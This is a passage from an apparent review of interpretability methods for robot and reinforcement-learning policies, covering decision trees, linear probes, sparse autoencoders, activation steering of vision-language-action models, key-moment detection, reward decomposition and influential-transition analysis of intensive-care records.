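Deploying the tree instead of the network also makes faults easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues traced the *Pong* failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to override that action. The solver found no other failures, which proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. They had no comparable way to check whether the network had faults.

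The tree still needs its own tests, and its 50 perfect games show that ordinary testing may reveal little. The tree may also wear out a motor that the network would have driven smoothly. If the tree's inputs come from a camera, a network has to produce them from the images, and an error by that network can reverse the tree's decision, as with the robot that misjudged whether the bread was in the microwave.

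Reading a rule also doesn't explain why training produced it. The racing program raises its target engine speed only within a thousandth of the centre line. On the easier track, programs without if-then rules were only 0.04 seconds a lap slower, so the rule may have almost no purpose, though a reader might take it for a subtle racing technique.

Whether the loss of performance is acceptable depends on what would otherwise control the system. Ault and colleagues argue that transport agencies are unlikely to install a neural network, because they have to answer for how their signals work. For such an agency, the relevant comparison is with the controller already at the junction rather than with a network. The readable policy beat that controller by up to 19.4 per cent. A company free to use either a network or a readable policy would have to weigh the network's extra performance against the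 ability to inspect and correct the policy. On HalfCheetah, for example, the network scored over 60 per cent more than SMOSE.

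## Reading the internal activations of robot policies

A company that chooses a neural network for its performance can still examine the network's internal activations. Attribution scores relate a policy's inputs to its actions but don't show the calculation in between. The activations are part of that calculation, and they may contain information that no sensor measures, such as whether a robot's foot is slipping.

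### A decision tree for each neuron

In a small network, a researcher can examine the neurons one at a time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did this to extract the substitute list of robot strategies mentioned earlier. They ran a policy in a simulator and recorded the simulator's state and every neuron's response. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the response from the state. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a combination of tests, such as "the pendulum is right of upright and swinging clockwise". The paths from all the trees form the list used in place of the network's unknown strategies.

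In an easily interpreted network, each route would match one neuron and no others. The mutual information gap measures how close a network comes to this. Mutual information, $I[z;P]$, is the amount by which a neuron's response $z$ reduces the uncertainty about whether route $P$ applies. Entropy, $H[P]$, is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the neuron. The gap compares the most informative neuron for each route with the runner-up and averages over all $K$ routes:

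$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Bigl(I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\neq i^*}\bigl(I[z^j;P_k]-I[z^j;P_k;P_{k^j}]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $i^*$ is the most informative neuron for route $k$, and $P_{k^j}$ is the route that neuron $j$ tracks best. The last term removes the overlap between similar routes. Suppose a route applies half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. The best neuron provides 0.8 bits about it and the runner-up 0.5 bits, but 0.2 of those 0.5 bits come only from the overlap with another route. The gap is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

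Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies for a pendulum and for HalfCheetah, using six small network designs. On HalfCheetah, the neural circuit policy design had the largest gap, 0.22 compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the others. It also had the smallest trees, with 3.9 routes per neuron compared with 5.6 to 6.0.

They then checked whether networks with larger gaps generally have shorter explanations. The rank correlations, with signs arranged so that a positive number means yes, were moderate:

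| | Number of routes per neuron | Length of each route |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Earlier research found that people understand shorter sets of rules faster, but Wang and colleagues did not test their trees on people. The gap and the explanation sizes also come from the same trees, so part of the correlation may reflect how the trees happened to split.

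The individual neurons are easier to judge. One HalfCheetah neuron's activation rose and fell with the gait, and its tree used the position of the rear thigh and the speed of the front shin to distinguish stance from flight. Maps of behaviour can't provide this kind of internal evidence for phases. Another neuron was most active when the robot landed too early or began to flip forward, so an engineer could monitor it for signs of a fall.

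This method depends on readable state variables. In a third test, a driving policy received only camera images, but the simulator supplied its trees with the car's heading error and distance from the lane centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that variables chosen by people may not capture everything a policy has learned. Their trees also use data from only one moment at a time, so they can't represent a strategy that depends on what happened earlier.

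### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Vision-language-action models have up to several billion parameters, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations.

These models divide the camera images and the instruction into tokens, which are image patches or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of activations, which each layer of the network recalculates. OpenVLA, one of the most studied models, outputs its action as a few more tokens. Models such as π0 and π0.5 have a second network, the action expert, which turns the results of the vision-language part into continuous movement.

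A linear probe tests whether activations contain a particular quantity. It needs recorded activations $x$ and a label for each one, such as the height of the robot's hand. Fitting the probe produces weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for the estimate

$$\hat y=w\cdot x+b$$

Researchers score the estimates on recordings they did not use for fitting. An $R^2$ of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that a weighted sum can recover the quantity, but not that the policy uses it. For example, a joint speed could pass from the input through every layer without affecting the action.

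A sparse autoencoder needs only activations, without labels. It learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training keeps $\hat x$ close to $x$ and most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero. The output for each token is a short list of active features, which someone still has to name. If the reconstruction is close, these features account for most of the variation in the activations, but the small remainder may still be essential to the robot.

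In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) showed this on π0.5. They averaged the activations of the 50 tokens that represent the model's upcoming movements and replaced them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction captured more than 95 per cent of the variation, but success on simulated tasks fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Treating each token separately avoided this drop.

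Treating tokens separately is not always enough. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* and captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in a middle layer of OpenVLA. OpenVLA's success rate still fell from 68 per cent to zero when they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 bins, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong bin, and the errors build up as the robot moves.

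Steering tests whether changing a policy's activations along a chosen direction changes its actions. A researcher chooses a direction $d$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces $x$ with $x+\alpha d$ while the policy is running, and records how the actions change. If they change as predicted and a random direction of the same size has little effect, then $d$ can influence behaviour in that way, but this does not prove that the policy normally uses it. A large $\alpha$ may create activations that never occur in ordinary operation, much as the blurred spot in a saliency test could act as a false target for a robot arm.

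### Finding "slow" inside a robot model

The first attempt to steer these models by their internal concepts was Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. The policies had all learned by imitating demonstrations. The study looked at feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

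Unlike the activation $f_i(x)$, the vector $w_i$ does not depend on the input. Each $w_i$ has the same format as the network's final output, so a program can name the vector by listing the words that $w_i$ makes most likely, without using robot recordings. For one vector in the language model underlying π0, these words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from each layer of the model before and after its robot training. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words followed a pattern. The proportion of interpretable vectors was similar before and after training, even though the trained model outputs only actions. The researchers then picked groups of vectors whose words concerned speed or height and held their activations at a fixed value.

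In simulation, the "fast" groups moved OpenVLA's hand 27.7 per cent further on average than the "slow" groups. This comparison doesn't show whether "fast" sped the robot up or "slow" held it back, but tests with a real UR5 arm suggest that "slow" held it back. In those tests, the "slow" and "low" groups changed the movements of π0-FAST, another model in the π0 family, but "fast" and "high" had little effect. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

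The real-arm speed test was also less realistic than the height test. Häon and colleagues calculated the steered actions at each step but carried out only the unsteered ones, so the arm never had to finish a task at the slower speed. They warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

### Positions are easier to recover than actions

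*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to four imitation-trained models, using recordings from simulated and real robots. The probes recovered the robot hand's position with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99. They also detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open. Scores for upcoming actions were well below those for position, and were about a third lower on real data than on simulated data.

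Some of these models receive proprioception as input, so recovering a position from the activations may only mean that the activations still contain that input. OpenVLA is more informative because it received one image and no proprioception, so the position must have come from the image.

The models could have a plan despite the low action scores. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that real demonstrations are noisy and that operators perform the same task in different ways. Their probes also examined only the vision-language part, before the model used its action expert or action tokens, so much of the action may not yet have been computed.

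They then used the probes for steering. If a probe's estimate $\hat y$ is outside the desired range, the smallest change that brings it to the nearest limit $y^*$ is

$$u=(y^*-\hat y)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

Suppose the probe estimates that the robot will lift a bowl by 15 cm and the limit is 10 cm. The formula shifts the activations just enough to lower the estimate to 10 cm. If the estimate is 8 cm, the program leaves the activations unchanged. The shift is guaranteed to change the probe's estimate, but a trial is needed to see what the arm will do.

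On real hardware, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by its handle in 14 per cent of attempts. At other times it held the rim, with a finger in the coffee. Steering raised the figure to 74 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for a better-worded instruction. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, steering raised its rate of choosing the banana from 52 to 100 per cent, in 50 attempts. The trial ended when the robot picked up the object, so it doesn't show whether the robot could have finished the job.

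These results are stronger evidence than a high probe score because the behaviour changed and the robot could still grasp things. But someone had to label examples of each choice. Directly restricting the commanded movement also worked well for a simple limit on lifting height, and it required no access to the network's activations.

### When the information is there but the robot ignores it

A robot may pick up the wrong object because its policy did not encode the instruction, or because the policy encoded it but acted on something else. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) fitted probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of tasks. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even though the policies did not reliably choose it. This rules out a complete loss of the information, but the finding is modest because the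 probes used the activations of the instruction tokens, which started out as the object's name.

Grant and colleagues found the same pattern across five imitation-trained models. Probes could distinguish kinds of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the scene usually influenced behaviour more than the instruction did. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Without any instruction, it succeeded on 31.6 per cent of tasks in a set where the scene gave strong clues to the goal, compared with 5.8 per cent in a set where the same scene allowed several goals.

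To find out where a policy turns a goal into movement, they recorded activations during one task and copied them into the action expert during another. π0.5 then followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, an earlier GR00T model 57.0 per cent, and SmolVLA, a smaller model, 52.1 per cent. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

On a real UR10e arm, copying the activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts with copied activations, the arm went to the old position, sometimes closing on empty air. It went to the object's new position when no activations were copied.

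They conclude that the action expert contains movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. I find the first claim more convincing than the second. They copied activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the policy has probably already converted the target's position into a movement. Replaying those activations should repeat the old movement even in a policy that locates objects well. Without the copied activations, the arm did find the moved object, so the policy's earlier layers must have used the camera.

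Other evidence supports the division between goal and movement. In SmolVLA, copying activations into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying them into the vision-language part usually made it stall. In four of the five models, changing activations at the instruction tokens could restore the right goal when the instruction was missing. An engineer could therefore start with the vision-language part when a robot makes a wrong choice, and with the action expert when it misses a grasp.

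### Naming features from video

The features of a sparse autoencoder are identified only by number, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) compared each feature's activity with video of the robot. If a feature is active whenever the gripper holds something and inactive otherwise, "holding an object" is a reasonable name.

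This resembles naming clusters of game screens, and here too a person can recognise things nobody thought to label. Naming each feature also takes time. A viewer may name a feature after the object in the gripper when the feature responds to the height of the arm, since a robot usually lifts what it holds. Swann and colleagues used steering to show that features could change the robot's behaviour, which rules out some of these mistakes but not all.

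### Naming features from events

Jin and colleagues automated more of the work. Their method starts from the robot's movement instead of the features:

1. Replace the path of the hand with the fewest straight segments that stay close to it. The points where the segments meet mark likely events, about four to seven in each run.
2. Group similar events within a task by their images, the robot's position and gripper, and how far the task has progressed. Keep only groups that occur in at least half of the runs.
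3. Score every feature by how well its activity around these events matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.

A vision-language model can then describe each group, for example as a grasp or a release, but its descriptions do not affect the scores. The method identifies events from the hand's path, so it misses anything that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

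Jin and colleagues tested the scores by switching off one feature at a time in imitation-trained models. In OpenVLA, switching off the top event features cut average success in simulation from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent. Switching off features that were merely very active near the events cut it to 63.8 per cent, and switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This suggests that the timing of a feature's activity helps to identify which features affect success.

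The results for π0.5 were quite different. Switching off single features in the vision-language part hardly changed the success rate. In the action expert, switching one off usually reduced the rate from 96 per cent to almost zero, whether the feature had a high event score or was active all the time. Removing any frequently active feature there seems to break the robot's control of its arm, so the drop is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

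Smaller changes were more informative. Increasing one feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it completed all 20 attempts. Changing another feature, which Jin and colleagues had picked at random, made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it completed all 30 attempts. The event scores were therefore not needed to find a useful control.

Strong steering can also be dangerous, so Jin and colleagues limited its strength on a real robot arm, where large changes could cause sudden movements near people. Within those limits, suppressing features in a late layer made the arm end up further from the coloured chips it was supposed to approach. They could weaken the arm's response to the instruction but could not reliably send it to the other colour.

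### Features with several dimensions

Each feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder has one strength and one direction. The position of a hand has three coordinates, so the autoencoder may divide it among many features, each active in a different part of the workspace. Someone who examined these features separately might never notice that together they represent the hand's position.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) represents each feature with a block of several numbers, usually three, which are active or inactive together. The overall size of a block shows how strongly its feature is present, and the proportions of its numbers show which variety of the feature it is. For instance, one block for containers represents different containers in different regions. The training data consisted of 52 million activations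 from 45,344 recorded episodes.

The activations of one block in π0.5 varied with the Cartesian position of the hand, even though the policy receives joint angles. In an earlier example, an engineer used trigonometry to calculate the height of a foot from its joints. π0.5 seems to have learned a similar combination, although no one designed it to. If this is common, readable quantities missing from a robot's inputs might be available inside its policy.

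I would want more evidence before relying on that, because the example comes from a single episode in which the hand's position also changes steadily with time. The policy also receives camera images, and the probes on OpenVLA showed that images alone can provide the position of a hand. One could separate these explanations by giving π0.5 the same images with different joint angles and checking whether the block changes.

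Steering gives stronger evidence for some other blocks. In the study, a policy was told to put one object in a basket, and the features at the object's name were changed so that it would choose another. Changing blocks made the policy put the substitute object in the basket in 93.3 per cent of 60 attempts, compared with 75.0 per cent for ordinary features. This took an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 ordinary features, although each block contains three numbers. When the changes were made to image tokens, ordinary features transferred better to new scenes.

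The study's most persuasive experiment used one block, which became active when π0.5 missed a grasp and tried again, to identify the training examples from which the robot learned to recover. The researchers found the moments in the demonstrations that activated this block and retrained the model so that it did not learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38 per cent of the training tokens. When they deliberately closed the gripper too early, the retrained policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the original policy and 4.3 seconds for one retrained with random moments removed instead. (These figures are from the study's table. Its text gives 14.3 seconds for the retrained policy and 1.9 for the original.) The retrained policy still completed all 20 ordinary tasks.

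### Linking features to failures

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses named features to explain what went wrong. Its method, MIND, starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A program gives each feature the name that best fits its activity, then checks the name on new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included a task that was not used to train the autoencoder or choose the names.

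If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. If the "closing next" feature is active and the "gripper near bowl" feature isn't, MIND reports a decision to close early. This is more specific than an alarm that only signals a problem. However, a feature may be inactive even though the policy represents the same fact in some other way.

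In simulation with π0.5, MIND detected failures as well as a program that used all the activations. The probability that a failed attempt received a higher alarm score than a successful one was 0.991 for MIND and 0.988 for the other program. On a real robot, neither of the two main monitors did detectably better than chance, partly because operators stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong.

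MIND's explanations were much less accurate than its alarms. It identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Its creators attribute this to the list of concepts, which omits stages of the task that would distinguish one type of failure from another.

In OpenVLA, steering by increasing a feature named for a direction of movement sent the arm that way for 12 of the 14 movements tested, but in π0.5 it sent the arm the opposite way. Increasing π0.5's feature for moving along the positive x axis reduced the share of such movements from 36 to 6 per cent. The name was accurate for predicting when the arm would move that way, but someone who relied on it to control the robot would have sent the arm the opposite way from the one intended.

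Every method here depends on choices people make. MIND can use only the concepts on its list, and Jin and colleagues' method finds events only in the hand's movement. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has people label a sample of features, then trains a classifier to label the rest. This saves much of the labeling work, but any category those people overlooked will also be missing from the classifier's labels.

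### Memorised features

A feature that seems to represent grasping may instead respond to a single demonstration. Swann and colleagues found features tied to particular episodes and report that fine-tuning on small datasets strengthens this memorisation. Larger datasets encourage more general features, as does knowledge insulation, which protects the vision-language part of the model from changes while the action expert is learning.

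According to the MIND paper, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. MIND argues that this low figure comes from averaging all the tokens in a frame, and that treating tokens separately yields many features whose names remain accurate on new episodes. Grant and colleagues' experiment, in which averaging destroyed information the robot needed, makes this plausible. But MIND and the Swann study count different things, so a few hundred reliable names can coexist with thousands of memorised features.

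The models' behaviour is another reason to suspect memorisation. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) compares robot models with a much simpler program that uses each model's internal representation to look up similar moments in the demonstrations. The lookup outperformed two of nine full models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and four of the nine on a version with altered scenes. Success on such tests therefore doesn't require a general understanding of objects.

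*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) compared five models before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO and found that the objects' physical properties became no more prominent in the models' activations. The comparison covered only 13 objects, but an engineer who hopes to read an object's weight from such a model's activations should first check that the information is there.

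### Policies that learned from rewards

Most of these studies concern policies that learned from demonstrations, as the table shows.

| Study | Training of the policies | Where the tests took place |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning; imitation for driving | Simulation |
| Häon and colleagues | Imitation | Simulation and a real arm |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Imitation | Simulation and a real arm |
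| Grant and colleagues | Imitation | Mostly simulation; one model on a real arm |
| Swann and colleagues | Imitation | Simulation and a real arm |
| Jin and colleagues | Imitation | Mostly simulation; one task on a real arm |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* | Imitation | Recorded data and a real arm |
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Imitation | Simulation and a real arm; steering only in simulation |

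The tools work the same way however a policy was trained. A probe needs activations and labels, and steering needs access to the running network. But findings about the features inside imitation-trained policies may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. An imitation-trained policy learns to reproduce what operators did, including how they recovered from missed grasps. A policy trained by reinforcement learning spends much of its training in situations created by its own mistakes, and is rewarded according to the results of its actions. It may therefore develop features for dangers that no demonstration includes. It may rely less on memorised episodes, or it may memorise quirks of the simulator instead.

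Unlike ordinary imitation learning, reinforcement learning also often produces a critic. Researchers could fit probes to it to find out which situations it rates as promising or dangerous.

Some robot models learn first from demonstrations and then from rewards. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how training on rewards changes models that produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. It focuses on the parts of the action expert that adjust its calculations at each refinement step. Some of the changes in these parts contained information about whether a task succeeded and how tasks were related. Steering with these changes improved the final policy further, so they affect behaviour.

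This describes what reinforcement learning added to the network, but not whether features such as "bowl grasped" keep their meaning. Researchers could test that by recording one model's activations in the same situations before and after reinforcement learning, then applying the original probes and feature names to both sets. If the names no longer fit afterward, an explanation written for the original model would be out of date once the robot began to learn from its own attempts.

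## Explaining behaviour over time: key moments, alternatives and stated reasons

A walking robot that chooses its joint targets 50 times a second makes 3,000 decisions a minute. Attribution scores and named internal features can describe any one of these decisions, but someone who has watched the robot fall usually wants to know when the trouble began and whether a different choice would have prevented the fall. Some robot and driving models also write out reasons before they act, but these reasons explain an action only if the action depends on them.

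### Finding the moments that matter

If a policy has a Q value for every action, a program can find key moments with much the same gap that VIPER used to choose training examples for trees. The importance of a state is its best Q value minus its worst:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Take a warehouse robot with three possible actions in three situations:

| Situation | Keep going | Brake | Swerve | Importance |
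|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 20 | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| A person steps out ahead | −80 | 15 | 5 | 95 |
| The load is already falling | −90 | −88 | −91 | 3 |

HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, uses this kind of gap to choose short clips that summarise an agent's behaviour. Here it would pick the moment when the person steps out. It would skip the falling load, despite this being the worst situation in the table, because by then no action makes much difference. An accident investigator would want to see both.

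As in VIPER, an unlikely worst action can inflate the gap. Subtracting the second-best value instead would give a gap of 1 for the aisle, 10 for the person and 2 for the load.

Continuous actions can't all be listed, but a program can sample actions close to the policy's choice and measure how far the critic's estimate falls. However, critics are unreliable for actions rarely tried in training. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead train a critic to estimate the future penalty for breaking safety rules, and call a state safety-critical if the estimate for the policy's action is above a set limit. This method finds dangerous moments even when the robot has no good option left, so it would include the falling load.

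### Working back from the result

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) look for important steps using only recorded episodes and each episode's final reward, without a critic or the policy's network. They fit a model that predicts the final reward from the episode, then take each step's importance from the model's weights.

A recurrent network first condenses the state and action at each step into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each list into a single number $f_t$. It takes account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes. The predicted reward is a weighted sum over the $T$ steps:

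$$\hat y=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t$$

A large weight $w_t$ marks an important step. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 60 is equally important in all of them. This suits games that start alike and unfold at a similar pace, but it would work poorly for a delivery robot, which might meet a pedestrian at step 60 one day and step 900 the next. Guo and colleagues also describe a version that calculates separate weights for each episode.

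EDGE was tested on *Pong* and on two contests between simulated bodies, one between a runner and a blocker and the other between a kicker and a goalkeeper. For each game, the method identified 30 steps that were commonly important in won episodes, and the agent was then made to act at random at those steps in 500 new rounds. Its win rate fell by 35.1 percentage points in the running game and 43.5 in the kicking game. The steps chosen by the best rival method caused drops of 33.9 and 41.2 points, so EDGE's lead in both contests is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. EDGE had a large lead only on *Pong*, where the drops were 65.5 and 30.3 points. The comparison does not include 30 randomly chosen steps, which would show how much any 30 random actions lower the win rate.

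Guo and colleagues provided better evidence that EDGE is useful by using it to repair the runner's policy. The runner often lost to an opponent that deliberately fell over, which made the runner fall too. In the lost games, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps in which the opponent did this. Hiding the opponent from the runner at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 25.4 for the best rival method.

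### What would have happened otherwise

Once a person knows which moment mattered, they may then ask what else could have happened. A counterfactual state is an altered version of the original state in which the policy would have acted differently, such as one with a slope of 8 degrees instead of 12. A counterfactual trajectory shows what would have followed if the policy had taken a different action from the same starting state.

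A counterfactual is only useful if it is physically reachable. In the earlier example, the two-link leg has its foot on the ground, its hip at 30 degrees and its knee at −67. A program searching for a small change that alters the policy's action might straighten the knee by 10 degrees. With the hip at the same height, that would put the foot nearly 3 cm below the floor. The network would still output an action for those joint angles, but no robot on that floor could produce them. Even a possible posture may be unreachable, because a leg can't jump from one pose to another in a fiftieth of a second.

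Changing an action raises a similar problem. Guo and colleagues point out that editing one action in a recording makes the rest of it unrealistic, because the later states and actions would have changed too. To test an explanation, they therefore replay the episode up to the important stretch, insert random actions there and let the policy finish the game. They score the explanation by

$$\log\frac{\text{steps changed}}{\text{steps in the episode}}-\log\frac{\text{change in reward}}{\text{largest possible change}}$$

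A lower score is better. The score is −3.0 if changing 5 per cent of the steps completely reverses the result, and −0.9 if changing 20 per cent causes half the largest possible change. EDGE had the best scores in all three games.

Such replays are easy in an emulator. In a robot simulator, a small error in the contact between foot and ground can determine whether the robot recovers or falls. On the real machine, nobody can reproduce the same footing, motor temperature and battery charge.

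Alternatives are even harder to assess for patients. Someone with much lower blood pressure would probably also have had different urine output, alertness and earlier treatment, so changing the blood pressure alone may describe a patient who could not exist. The record also contains only the result of the treatment the doctors chose, and patients who received a different dose may have been sicker in ways nobody wrote down.

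### Which goal an action serves

In the warehouse example, braking had a value of 15 and swerving a value of 5, but these totals don't show what was wrong with swerving. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the reward separate. If the reward is a sum of several terms, its expected total is also a sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Each $Q_i$ is the expected return from one reward term, assuming the robot keeps following the policy it learned from all the terms together. If the critic for speed were instead trained as though the robot would go as fast as possible from then on, it would give a different number, and the parts would no longer add up to the total expected return.

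Suppose a four-legged robot reaches a patch of gravel:

| Action | Speed | Energy | Safety | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot across | 12 | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| Walk across | 8 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| Go round | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

The robot walks across. Compared with trotting, walking loses 4 points for speed but gains 1 for energy and 5 for safety, so safety is the main reason. Compared with going round, walking is slightly less safe but gains 2 points each for speed and energy. The right explanation therefore depends on which alternative the person has in mind. This method divides a return among the designer's goals, whereas the Shapley values for performance described earlier divide it among the policy's inputs.

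The name of a reward term can be misleading if the designer has mixed another goal into it. In the Madrid heating controller, the penalty for electricity shrinks when the rooms are uncomfortable. An action with a better "energy" score might therefore make the house less comfortable without using any less electricity. Some rewards can't be split into terms, such as the earlier sepsis system's single reward for survival.

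### Progress and risk on one graph

Shefin and colleagues use a similar division to explain safety. For a finished policy, they train the risk critic described above and a second critic that estimates future reward. They also cluster recorded states and draw the clusters as a graph, with arrows showing the agent's actions and the probability of each move. The graph describes each cluster in ordinary English, using phrases supplied by the user, and shows its average reward and risk estimates. If a separate safety policy can override the main one, labels on the arrows show which policy usually chose the action.

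In the xSRL user study, 270 people judged a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They were split into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three types of explanation and three safety mechanisms. The explanation was either the two critics' estimates for single states, the graph without those estimates, or the full xSRL graph. Participants predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would arrive safely. They did this for the agent under attack, first without its safety mechanism and then with it.

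| | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph did most of the work. Adding the risk estimates made no difference for the unprotected agents, for which an explanation of danger should matter most. For the protected agents, almost all of the 3.7-point improvement came from one of the three safety mechanisms. With the other two, the full graph did about one point better and one point worse than the plain graph. (For the mechanism that made the difference, the paper gives a score of 40.2 per cent with the plain graph, but its own average of 73.7 would require about 68.)

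The graphs also described the agents only roughly. They predicted 63 per cent of the original agent's actions and about a third of the protected agents' actions, so a person could understand a graph perfectly and still often be wrong about what the agent would do next. The normalised error of the risk estimates ranged from 33 to 63 per cent across five agents, although the paper's introduction gives it as under 33.5 per cent.

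### The records behind a treatment policy

Hospitals can't test a treatment policy on patients just to see whether it works, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from records of what doctors did. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) explain this estimate rather than the policy's choices. They look for the recorded moments that affect it most and ask a clinician whether those moments are believable.

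Each moment is a transition, which consists of a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the next state. If $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$, the influence of that transition is

$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

Gottesman and colleagues divide the size of this change by the size of the original estimate and flag any transition where the result exceeds 5 per cent. Recalculating the estimate thousands of times would be slow, so they derived formulas that give the exact influence for several common estimators. Their experiments mainly use an estimator that averages over similar recorded cases. A transition strongly influences this estimator's result if few other cases are similar and the transition leads to an unusually good or bad result.

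They first tried this on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the true value. With plenty of data, the estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value and the method flagged nothing. With less data, the estimate was wrong by 38 per cent, and the method flagged a sequence that ended where no recorded case resembled the policy's next step. In such a case, a program can reject the estimate without a doctor's input.

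The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Gottesman and colleagues used 346 patient records to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The state had 29 clinical variables, the actions were 16 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs, and the reward depended on the patient's next blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases.

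The method flagged six transitions, and an intensive-care specialist reviewed them with the readings from before and after. In one, which had an influence of 29 per cent, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but nobody gave treatment. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, so the specialist judged that the reading was either an error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. In another, a patient suddenly deteriorated but treatment appeared only at the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After Gottesman and colleagues corrected these two records, neither was influential enough to be flagged.

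Reviewing six moments instead of almost 7,000 is a good use of a specialist's time. But the method removes one transition at a time, so it could miss two similar faulty records if removing either one alone barely changes the estimate. Even accurate records can give a wrong estimate if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the data. The specialist's review made the estimate more trustworthy but did not show that the policy would help patients.

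### Reasons that a model writes out

Some vision-language-action models state in words what they are about to do. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes robot policies that write out reasoning steps, including the positions of objects and the next movement, before they output an action. This improved performance without extra robot data but made the robots slower. People could also correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these corrections raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

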